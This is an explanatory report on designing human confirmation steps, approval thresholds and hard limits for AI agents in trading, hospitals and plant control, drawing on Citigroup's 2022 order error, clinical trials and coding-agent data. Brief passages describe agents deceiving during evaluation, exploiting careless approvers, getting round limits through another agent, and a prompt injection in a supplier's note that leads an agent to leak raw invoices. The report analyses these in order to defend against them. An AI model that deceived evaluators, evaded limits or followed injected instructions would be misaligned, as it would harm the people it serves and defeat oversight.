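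Planted errors can also be used to measure h. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide written with the consultancy Capgemini, recommends regularly testing human supervisors on cases with known answers. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions, because a low rate may mean they are approving requests without checking them. But a low rate is also normal when the agent is usually right. If p is 1% and the reviewer catches half of the errors, even a conscientious reviewer will reject only about one request in 200. The rejection rate can't distinguish that reviewer from a careless one unless someone also knows how many errors there were.

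The cost c is mostly the reviewer's time and the wait for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who is available in any given period with probability a, so the average wait is 1/a periods. If a pharmacist is free in one five-minute period out of four, a request waits 20 minutes on average.

The agent can often use that time to keep searching. In the model, an agent that lacks one piece of information can search for it or ask. Another search is worthwhile if it costs less than its chance of success multiplied by the combined cost of the answer and the wait, which success would avoid. In one example, the agent should keep searching, even after sending its question, until it finds the information or five searches have failed. A clinical agent could keep looking through the records for a missing kidney test while its request waits, and withdraw the request if it finds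 one.

### Where the rule breaks down

#### Nobody knows the error rate

For a new drug, an unusual market or a new version of the model, there may be no relevant record from which to estimate p. The organisation can then use the rule to find the error rate above which confirmation is worthwhile. That rate is 8% for the small share order and 40% for the setpoint change, so a rough estimate of p is enough. It is one in 2,500 for the token transfer and about one in 450,000 for potassium. Nobody can be sure that a new system's error rate is below those levels, so the organisation should require confirmation for both at least until it has evidence.

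#### The worst loss is too large to average

The rule treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5 million as equal to a certain loss of $5,000. A large bank might accept that, but a small broker should not if losing $5 million would bankrupt it. Averages are also misleading when the worst outcome has not happened yet, as at T2 before its last batch. An organisation should therefore set a separate limit on the worst loss it will risk.

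#### The same mistake repeats

The rule applies to one action at a time, but software faults repeat. Suppose 1% of an agent's trading runs contain a fault, and a faulty run places 240 bad share orders before anyone notices. The loss from one faulty run is 240 × $500 = $120,000 before any recovery. Reviewing the first order of each run costs $2 and would prevent an average loss of 0.5 × 0.01 × $120,000 × 0.1 = $60. Confirming the first order of each run is therefore worthwhile, even though confirming every order is not. A cap on repeated orders would limit the loss if the reviewer misses the fault.

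#### Reviewers get tired

The catch rate h depends on how many requests the reviewer handles, so requiring approval for low-risk actions can increase losses from high-risk ones. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 token transfers a day and catches half of the errors, leaving an average loss of $1,000 a day. The firm then adds 180 small share orders a day to the same queue, and the catch rate falls to 10%. The remaining loss on the transfers rises to $1,800 a day. The extra reviews prevent about $9 of daily losses on the share orders and cost $360.

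*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to reduce the number of actions people must review. Software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows those on a list of low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. This method depends heavily on accurate lists, because no person reviews a dangerous action that is on the low-risk list.

### Approval, monitoring or a ban

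Some designers would avoid these estimates and require approval for every irreversible action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes this position and gives deleting files, sending emails and making purchases as examples. It also recommends more scrutiny for actions that affect other people, cost a lot or are new to the agent. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between agents and people, would build the requirement into software by marking irreversible actions as needing approval.

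Such a rule is easy to write, enforce and audit. It also works when nobody knows p or L, which is when the calculation is weakest. But it treats a routine meeting reminder like a transfer of $10,000, so reminders will fill the reviewer's queue. It can also miss severe harm from actions that look reversible, such as pausing an infusion that supports a patient's blood pressure. The rule is a sensible default for actions that nobody has assessed, but it is likely to waste the reviewer's attention on frequent actions with a known, small loss.

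The main alternative is to let the agent proceed while a person or a program watches and can interrupt. Anthropic favours this approach, partly because experienced users of its coding agent approve fewer steps individually but interrupt more often. In terms of the rule, monitoring raises q. If it raises q by Δq, it saves

p × L × r × Δq

per action. Take an action with a p of 1%, an L of $20,000 and full recovery if someone notices in time. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 saves $80 each time. For a token transfer r is 0, so monitoring saves nothing on a transfer already sent, although it may prevent the next one. Monitoring therefore suits actions with a long undo window, while irreversible actions need a check before they run.

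#### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) argues that an agent's autonomy is a design choice, separate from its ability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each step, or let a weak one work alone on a narrow task. The paper defines five levels of autonomy by what the user still has to do.

| User's role | What the agent does | How the user keeps control |
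|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | Plans the work and makes the decisions |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can edit the plan or take over at any time |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Gives feedback and can pause the agent |
| Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves or rejects |
| Observer | Makes every decision | Can only read the logs and switch the agent off |

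The scale defines what a person must be able to do at each level. A plant that calls its operators "collaborators" must give them working manual controls, whereas an approver needs only a way to reject an action. Feng and colleagues acknowledge unsolved problems at the approver level, where users may approve without thinking and an agent with goals of its own could exploit this to gain more freedom.

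One proposal is for an independent body to test agents and certify the highest level of autonomy each may have. The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a threshold, a user gives it more and more help until it passes, and the amount of help determines its level. But the help an agent needs depends on its ability, which the scheme is meant to keep separate from autonomy. A success rate also counts all failures equally. An agent that completes 99% of its drug orders correctly could pass without help, however dangerous the errors in the other 1% are.

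The certificate also gives the whole agent a single level. The roles are more useful when someone assigns them to each kind of action.

#### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that no permission level justifies building a fully autonomous agent, which they define as a system that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. They reviewed agent products and research against a list of values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up control. They found no clear benefit from the final step to full autonomy. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

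They acknowledge the opposing view that fully autonomous systems could offset human error, help explain human intelligence or bring large economic gains. They reply that people should keep some control even over a system with general human-level ability. A critic could also point to the sepsis studies, since requiring a person to approve each step can cause a fatal delay.

The two sides disagree less about these actions than the title suggests. An insulin pump changes its own flow up to 288 times a day without approval, but it runs fixed code within fixed limits, so it isn't fully autonomous in this sense. Mitchell and colleagues prefer such semi-autonomous systems.

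A list of tools and their reversibility classes covers only the actions someone has described. An agent that can write a program and run it on a live trading, clinical ordering or plant control system can take actions that are not on the list, so nobody has set permissions for them. Coding agents now routinely write and run programs, so limiting which systems those programs can reach matters more than limiting whether agents write code. For example, an agent can safely test a program on a copy of a plant's data if the program cannot reach the plant.

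### What the 2026 frameworks recommend

The most detailed official guidance comes from Singapore's IMDA. It recommends requiring approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and also for unusual behaviour, for example when an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also suggests letting users set their own thresholds, such as a purchase amount above which the agent must ask.

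The framework includes a case from Dayos, a company that automates office software and used an agent to replace its own IT request system. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
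| 30% | Changes to the list of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

The third question usefully adds to severity and reversibility, because a confirmation step is pointless if nobody can carry it out properly. But the assessment also has to include the detection lag, as the top row shows. Dayos treats the actions in that row as fully reversible, and an administrator can withdraw access in seconds. But if the agent gives access to the wrong person, that person has little reason to report it and may have copied confidential files by the next audit, which may be two weeks away.

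IMDA also recommends that systems refuse an action by default when the approval process fails, for instance because no supervisor can be reached. This is right for a payment, which can usually wait. If the refused action is an urgent antibiotic order for septic shock, staff would need a treatment protocol they can follow without the agent.

The World Economic Forum proposes a separate written authorisation for each workflow in which an agent is used. The authorisation sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For each action with serious consequences, it records whether the action is reversible, which check applies, who approves it and where the request goes if that person does not decide. Irreversible actions get stricter limits. An agent authorised to reorder office supplies would need another authorisation to buy shares.

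The guide also says that an agent given a task by another agent may do only what both are allowed to do. If a research agent with no trading rights asks a trading agent to buy shares, the trading agent must refuse. Without this rule, an agent could get around its own limits by asking another agent to act.

Both documents are voluntary. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement of the IMDA framework's first version, presents it as guidance to organisations. Both documents are good sources of questions to ask and records to keep, but neither gives an acceptable error rate for a trade, a drug order or a valve movement, so an organisation has to set its own. The case studies in the IMDA framework come mostly from companies describing their own systems.

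### Widening a permission

A new agent should start with low-stakes, reversible actions and earn more freedom by performing them well. The World Economic Forum recommends writing down in advance what evidence each increase will require, which makes it harder to lower the standard once people are used to the agent.

The rule can turn such evidence into a spending limit. Rearranged, it gives the loss below which confirmation does not pay:

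L = c / (h × p × (1 − qr))

For token transfers with a p of 1%, the limit is $2 / (0.5 × 0.01) = $400. The agent could send up to $400 alone, with a cap on the daily total to keep repeated transfers from adding up. Raising the limit to $4,000 would require showing that p is at most 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 flawless transfers, compared with about 300 for the $400 limit.

The count has to include every transfer in the trial, because an operator who restarts it after each mistake will eventually get a flawless run by luck. An agent that is wrong on 1% of transfers has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 300 without an error.

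For some permissions, no realistic track record would be long enough to justify them. A hospital would need about 1.35 million flawless orders to show that the potassium order doesn't need confirmation. Even then, the record would count only if later patients resembled the earlier ones.

An agent's track record also applies only to the conditions it worked under. Success with small orders in a calm market is weak evidence that it can handle large orders in a falling one. The World Economic Forum warns that an agent may behave deceptively during evaluation, so reviewers should keep checking a random sample of its actions after they stop approving each one. Utah's prescription pilot plans to do this.

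Organisations can widen access by adding users and tools as well as by raising a numerical limit. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, released two coding agents in October 2025 to its own staff only. Staff could use them only on low-risk systems and could not connect them to outside tools. IMDA reports that the next phase adds developers at other agencies, then contractors, along with a list of approved tools. Adding one group or tool at a time makes it easier to find the cause when errors increase.

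### Narrowing it again

An agent's permissions should narrow when the evidence behind them no longer applies. IMDA recommends a review after a change of model, tools, working conditions or legal requirements, or after a drop in performance. A small change to the instructions may need only a light check, while a new model may need a full one. Feng and colleagues would require a new certificate after any change to the agent's specifications or surroundings, with a faster procedure for minor updates. A new model may be better on average but still make mistakes the old one did not, so the old error count is no longer a safe basis for estimating p.

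Errors can also trigger an automatic reduction in what an agent may do alone. If an agent's error rate is supposed to be 1%, four or more errors in 100 actions would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so an organisation could then require confirmation again while someone investigates. For an action that can kill, a single serious error should be enough to restore confirmation.

An organisation can reasonably let software narrow an agent's permissions at once but require a person to widen them. The organisation can usually reverse an unnecessary reduction with some delay, whereas a mistaken increase may cause a permanent loss. The exception is an agent whose work cannot stop. For example, switching off an insulin pump's automatic control without warning could hurt the patient, so the pump returns to a preset rate instead.

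Changes in an agent's surroundings can also be reasons to narrow its permissions. At night, fewer people may be available to notice a mistake, which lowers q. A broker's outage can make it impossible to sell surplus shares, which lowers r. A hospital that lets an agent start morphine infusions after a nurse confirms them should withdraw that permission when the patient's breathing monitor fails, even if the agent has never made a mistake.

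## When a human confirmation step catches errors

A nurse who confirms an agent's morphine infusion protects the patient only if she would refuse a wrong one. The catch rate in the permission rule is the share of wrong actions that reviewers refuse. It depends partly on how busy and tired they are, what the confirmation screen shows, and what they have to do to get past it.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

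On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the wrong box and created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator, fined the firm £27.8 million, and its *Final Notice* (2024) is the fullest account of the error.

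The order form had separate boxes for a dollar value and a number of share index units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so entering the dollar amount as units made the basket more than 7,000 times too large. The basket contained orders in 349 stocks across 13 countries.

The trader checked the total, but in only one field. That field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was unavailable that morning, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

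At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings. It showed only 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens, and the trader could continue without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), which imposed a separate fine of £33.9 million, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks that no trader could override. The rest were soft blocks. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft blocks with one click, and chose to override them.

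One soft limit, set at $100 million, applied to the value of the whole basket. The order was thousands of times larger, but because the price data was missing, the warning showed only that the value was not available.

The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion because each was for more than $2 billion or more than 200 million shares. A second pop-up then correctly showed the total value of the other 291 orders as about $196 billion and asked the trader to confirm them, and the trader clicked "OK". This prompt was short and included the key figure, but it required only another click and appeared less than a minute after the list of 711 warnings.

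| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after they began to execute | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Only automatic controls had stopped any of the basket before the trader cancelled it. The team that normally watched such orders was on planned leave, and the team covering for them did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A third team raised the problem by email at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader cancelled.

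The trader noticed the mistake at 9:07 on a separate risk screen. It showed a growing $800 million short position, which gains when prices fall, instead of a long position of about $1.1 billion. The trader cancelled the basket at 9:10, after several attempts. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million, or about 3.4% of their value.

The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and London added one eleven days after the mistake.

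### A click compared with typing

A doctor with several patients' records open can easily enter one patient's order in another's record. Hospitals used to learn of such mistakes mainly from voluntary reports, which suggested about nine a year at an average hospital. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) found a way to count these mistakes automatically, then tested two confirmation steps in a randomised trial.

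Their measure, called retract-and-reorder, identifies cases in the hospital's records where a clinician places an order for one patient, retracts it within ten minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next ten. When the researchers asked clinicians about 223 of these events, 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. Using the measure, they estimated that there were 5,246 such orders in four hospitals in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact*, an overview of Adelman's research, gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders and adds that one in six clinicians made the mistake that year.

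The trial covered 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions between December 2010 and June 2011.

| Step before ordering | Odds of a retract-and-reorder event, compared with no extra step | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| See the patient's name, sex and age, then click to confirm | 16% lower | 2% to 28% lower |
| Type the patient's initials, sex and age to open the order screen | 40% lower | 29% to 50% lower |

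Typing reduced errors two and a half times as much as clicking, probably because people can click without reading the name, whereas typing makes them think about which patient they mean. About 60% of the errors remained even with typing.

The measure counts only mistakes that the same clinician noticed and corrected within minutes. The trial could not show directly whether unnoticed mistakes, which are more dangerous, fell by the same proportion. The clinicians were also checking their own choice of patient. Someone reviewing an agent's order may not have a particular patient in mind until the request arrives, so typing could help less.

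The benefit per order is small because the error is rare. At 58 errors per 100,000 orders, a 40% reduction prevents about 23 errors, or one for every 4,300 orders. If typing takes five seconds and a hospital requires it for every order, preventing one error takes about six hours of staff time. That time is well spent when the wrong patient could receive a dangerous drug, but not when the order is a meal change.

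Later work supports the basic finding. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports 35% fewer near misses over eight weeks in an emergency department that made clinicians re-enter the patient's identity.

Displaying patients' photographs in the electronic record can also reduce wrong-patient orders without interrupting anyone. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, which covers more than 2.5 million orders, reports significantly fewer of these errors when the patient's photograph was displayed. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found 40% lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event at a children's hospital system when the record had a photograph (*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*). Neither study assigned photographs at random, and staff may be less likely to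 photograph patients who arrive in an emergency, when mistakes are more common.

Limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time did not reduce errors in a randomised trial and several other studies. Clinicians got around the limit in risky ways, such as using a colleague's login. US guidance used to recommend the limit, but *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* explains that the updated guidance has dropped it.

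### Medication alerts that staff override

Clinicians override most of the warnings hospital software gives them about drug orders. A December 2025 review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites an earlier study in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%.

Clinicians are right to override a useless alert, so a high override rate does not prove that they are careless. The review describes a large medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Staff later judged 92% of them to be clinically insignificant, which left about four useful alerts per admission. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it, which cut the number of alerts by 75%. If the redesign removed only insignificant alerts, about a third of the remaining twelve would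 have been useful.

People who routinely override alerts may also override useful ones out of habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become automatic. The evidence that alert volume causes this is weaker than the override rates might suggest. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study of nurses in UK hospitals. Those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than ten. But the nurses with more alerts may also have had more patients or sicker ones, and their vigilance was self-reported.

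Clinicians respond differently to an alert that applies to few patients and gives a specific reason. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 such alerts, or 37%. The alerts warned about common painkillers, such as ibuprofen, in patients whose genes slow the body's removal of some of these drugs.

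Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% (37 of 949) when the patient had not. They were apparently taking the patient's history into account, although a drug that a patient tolerated before may not be safe now. An organisation that judged its reviewers only by the overall override rate of 37% would miss this difference.

### Milford Haven and the limits on alarms

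On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. An electrical storm had disrupted the plant that morning, and staff then faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

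At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, liquid built up in a vessel because its outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the causes an excessive number of alarms, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. There were so many alarms that the operators could not pick out the important ones. Operators at Texas City later made a similar mistake with too few alarms.

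The equipment users' association EEMUA published a guide to alarm systems in 1999, and HSE summarised its principles in a free information sheet the next year. The current edition, the fourth, is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines EEMUA's limits with those of two other standards bodies.

| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
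|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes in steady running | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes during an upset | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. The target alarm rate for steady running is based on the roughly ten minutes an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond before the next alarm.

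The final alarm rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times the upper target for a plant upset. Many plants have had trouble meeting such targets. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso site where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 118 every ten minutes.

HSE also advises that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. The same test is useful for an agent's approval requests. If a reviewer could not do anything different after reading a request, the agent should log the action instead of asking for approval.

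### How people supervise coding agents

Software developers have the most experience of approving an agent's actions. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and, separately, sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. A person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of the customers' tool calls. That figure is an average across all those calls, so it doesn't show how often a person checked the 0.8% that appeared irreversible.

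Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

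On this evidence, Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The interruptions suggest that many experienced users are paying attention, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors users caught. Users most often interrupted to add missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

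The figures have other limits:

- Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound.
- The sample covers one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering.
- The researchers could not link a customer's calls into complete tasks or reliably separate real work from tests.
- Users with 750 sessions are people who chose to keep using the product, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

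Software is easier to check than most clinical or plant work because a developer can run the code and often restore the earlier version, whereas a pharmacist has to review a dose without trying it first.

Approval rates are even harder to interpret. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. Like a low rejection rate, this could mean that careful users are approving a reliable agent's actions, or that careless users are approving an unreliable agent's actions. Only a test with planted errors could show which.

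Developers of coding agents have tried to reduce the number of confirmation prompts. Anthropic has an automatic mode in which a second program blocks dangerous actions. The mode was designed to prevent incidents like one in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). According to Anthropic, the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

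Cursor, which makes another coding agent, also uses software to review actions that its existing rules do not cover. Cursor's *Auto review* reports that this reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. The agent receives an explanation and can often find a safer way to continue, so only about 7% of chats are interrupted even once. That figure measures convenience, not how many dangerous actions the software let through.

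### Designing the confirmation step

#### Keep the requests few

The alarm target gives a starting limit of about one request every ten minutes, or 48 in an eight-hour shift. The limit is per person, so an organisation has to add up the requests each reviewer gets from all its agents. If five agents each send a pharmacist one request every ten minutes, the pharmacist gets one every two minutes. Existing alarms and messages also count towards the limit. The limit comes from plant control rooms, and a reviewer who has to read a patient's history may manage fewer requests.

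#### Ask for one decision at a time

A prompt should cover actions that a person would accept or reject for the same reason. Citigroup's trader was making one decision, to sell a basket worth $58 million. One prompt about the total was better than 349 separate prompts, because most people would stop reading long before the end. By contrast, an order for morphine and an order for a blood test need separate decisions, even if the agent prepares them together.

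#### Show the effect and the time left to undo it

A useful confirmation prompt describes what will happen, so "Delete 14 branches from the shared server, including three that colleagues changed this week" is better than "Delete 14 branches". It also includes a comparison, such as the usual size of an order, because a reviewer may not notice a few extra digits. Knowing how long an action can be undone helps reviewers decide how much care to take. They can approve a queued share order quickly if they can cancel it until morning, but should take longer over a payment that nobody can recall.

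The facts shown to the reviewer should come from a source other than the agent. An agent that has misread a dose will probably write a convincing explanation of the wrong dose. If an important figure is missing, the software should block approval. At Citigroup, the software instead displayed a number that looked right and let the trader continue.

#### Ask for an entry instead of a click

The reviewer should type whichever detail would do the most harm if wrong, such as the patient, the dose, the amount or the recipient. If Citigroup's second pop-up had included a field for the intended value in dollars, the trader would probably have typed 58 million, and the software could have detected the difference from $196 billion. The prompt should hide the agent's figure until the reviewer has entered one, so that the reviewer can't copy it.

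Adelman and colleagues tested retyping as a confirmation step for a patient's identity, not for doses or payments, so its effect on those is uncertain. Retyping also takes time, and people who have to do it constantly may start to do it without thinking. An organisation should reserve it for actions that could cause a large loss and can be undone only for a short time.

#### Add a second person only if the check is independent

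If the first reviewer catches a share h₁ of errors and the second catches a share h₂ of those that remain, together they catch

combined catch rate = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂)

If two reviewers work independently and each catches 40% of errors, together they catch 64%. That falls to 46% if the second reviewer usually trusts the first and catches only 10% of the remaining errors. The second review then adds little, as in the UCSF overdose, where each person trusted an earlier check. The second reviewer should work out the answer from the patient's record or the client's request before seeing what the first reviewer decided.

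#### State what happens if nobody answers

Every confirmation request needs a deadline that leaves time to act and a default action if no one answers. Suppose a reactor has a process safety time of 40 minutes and engineers allow half of it, 20 minutes, for a correction. If detection takes two minutes and the equipment and process need eight to respond, the operator has ten minutes to answer. If the operator hasn't answered by then, an automatic system should bring the plant to its safe state.

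An unanswered payment request can expire, but an unanswered request for an urgent antibiotic should pass to a second doctor well before the deadline. An approval should expire when conditions change, because the action may no longer make sense after a new blood test result or a sharp move in the share price. It should also expire if the agent alters any detail of the action.

### Two prompts for one drug order

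Suppose a doctor wants to give 1.0 mg of intravenous morphine to an 84-year-old woman who weighs 45 kg. The agent misses the decimal point and prepares an order for 10 mg. The hospital's software allows single doses of up to 10 mg for adults, so no hard limit blocks the order. That dose could stop her breathing.

| Part of the prompt | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "6 orders ready for bed 12" | "1 order: morphine into a vein" |
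| Patient | Bed number only | The doctor types the patient's initials, sex and age |
| Dose | In a list that the doctor has to open | The doctor types the intended dose, then sees "You entered 1 mg. The order is for 10 mg." |
| Risk | "14 warnings" | "Age 84, 45 kg, no breathing monitor. 10 mg could stop her breathing." |
| Undo window | Not given | "You can cancel until the nurse gives the dose, due at 14:20. After that she may need naloxone within minutes." |
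| Choices | "Approve all" or "Cancel all" | "Correct to 1 mg", "Return to the agent" or "Do not order" |
| No answer | Not given | "If you do not answer by 14:10, nobody gives the drug and the request goes to the on-call doctor." |

In the bad version of the confirmation step, the doctor has to open the list, find the morphine order and notice one extra digit in the dose. "Cancel all" would also delay the other five orders, which may be correct, so she has a reason to click "Approve all". In the good version, she only has to know the dose she wants. The software finds the difference between that dose and the order, and doesn't let her approve 10 mg.

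With the good prompt, the agent saves less time, because typing the patient's details and the dose takes almost as long as writing a simple order. The hospital should therefore use the prompt for drugs such as morphine and let the agent order a routine blood test without it. The prompt also cannot detect a mistake in the doctor's own intention. If she wrongly believed that 10 mg was suitable, her entry would match the agent's order. The patient's age, weight and lack of monitoring might make her reconsider, but an independent pharmacist would be a better safeguard.

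A hospital could compare the two versions by assigning doctors to them at random, as Adelman and colleagues did. It could adapt their measure by counting orders that a doctor approves, cancels within ten minutes and then replaces with a different dose. A trading firm could count approved orders that someone cancels or offsets just as quickly. Some of these reversals would be changes of mind, so the organisation would have to ask a sample of reviewers what happened. The count would leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, so the organisation would still need tests that use planted errors.

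## Hard limits and automatic stops

A reviewer who checks actions one at a time can approve each one correctly and still miss their combined effect. Suppose a clinical agent orders 1 g of paracetamol, a normal adult dose, and a fault makes it repeat the order every hour. After ten hours the patient has had 10 g, against a usual daily maximum of 4 g, and may suffer serious liver damage. To prevent this, a hospital needs a hard limit, enforced outside the agent, that neither the agent nor the person confirming its orders can override.

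Some combinations of actions are dangerous even when no total exceeds its limit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead it to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse. The software would have to track where the file's contents came from, because a numerical limit would not help.

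### A limit per order and a limit on the total

Suppose a faulty trading agent places 1,000 orders a minute, each for $2,000 of shares. The firm has capped each order at $10,000, so every order passes. An additional cap of $500,000 on the total value of the orders would stop the agent after 250 orders, or 15 seconds.

| Time since the fault began | Orders attempted | Shares bought with only the per-order cap | Shares bought with both caps |
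|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 250 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 minute | 1,000 | $2 million | $500,000 |
| 5 minutes | 5,000 | $10 million | $500,000 |
| 10 minutes | 10,000 | $20 million | $500,000 |

If selling the shares again costs 0.5% of their value, the firm loses $100,000 after ten minutes with only the per-order cap, and $2,500 if it also has the $500,000 limit. To get the same protection from the per-order cap alone, the firm would have to set it at $50, which would make the agent useless. The firm still needs a per-order cap, because without one, a single order with a misplaced decimal point could use up the whole $500,000.

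The software should count each order toward the limit when the agent sends it. If it counts only completed trades and the confirmations arrive 30 seconds late, the agent can send another 500 orders, worth $1 million, before the count catches up. The software should also add purchases and short sales together instead of subtracting one from the other. Knight Capital's unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion, but subtracting the short sales from the purchases would have shown only $350 million.

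### Limits in trading

US brokers must limit total exposure as well as single orders. The Market Access Rule (17 CFR § 240.15c3-5, 2011) requires a broker to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. The broker must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an inappropriate price or size, individually or over a short period. These financial controls must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's agent cannot change them.

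The rule lets brokers choose their own thresholds. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of examination findings and good practice, lists brokers whose limits were unreasonable for their business. Others had no procedures to ensure that temporary limit increases ended, or relied on several separate controls without considering them together.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) also requires a firm that trades by algorithm to set a maximum number of repeated executions. When the algorithm reaches that number, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The function cannot reverse completed trades, so a firm that used it after ten minutes in the example above would still own $20 million of shares. Monitoring systems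 must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and in five seconds the agent in that example would send about 83 more orders.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, treats a block as hard only if neither the trader nor the trading desk can override it. Traders must not get round a block by splitting an order into slices, and firms should check the total of the slices as well as each one. ESMA also treats trading as algorithmic if software chose the price, quantity or timing, even when a trader authorises every order. An investment firm in the EU therefore cannot use a confirmation step as a substitute for hard limits on its agent.

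US exchanges add a limit on price:

price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average trade price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the bands for shares above $3 are 5% above and below that price for larger companies and 10% for most others, so a large company's share with a reference price of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. Trading in a share pauses for five minutes if the best offer to buy stays at the upper band for 15 seconds, or if the best offer to sell stays at the lower band for that long. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the body that runs the bands, counts 97,195 of these 15-second states and 10,763 pauses in 2025, so about nine in ten states ended without a pause.

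The bands restrict price but not quantity, so a faulty agent can keep buying inside them. They also move with the market, so an agent that slowly pushes a price up raises the bands too. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves wider overnight bands of 20%, without automatic pauses, with an expected start of 6 December 2026. A share that ended the day and the early evening at $60 could then trade between $48 and $72 overnight, so a firm whose agent trades at night needs a tighter price limit of its own.

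### Dose limits in infusion pumps

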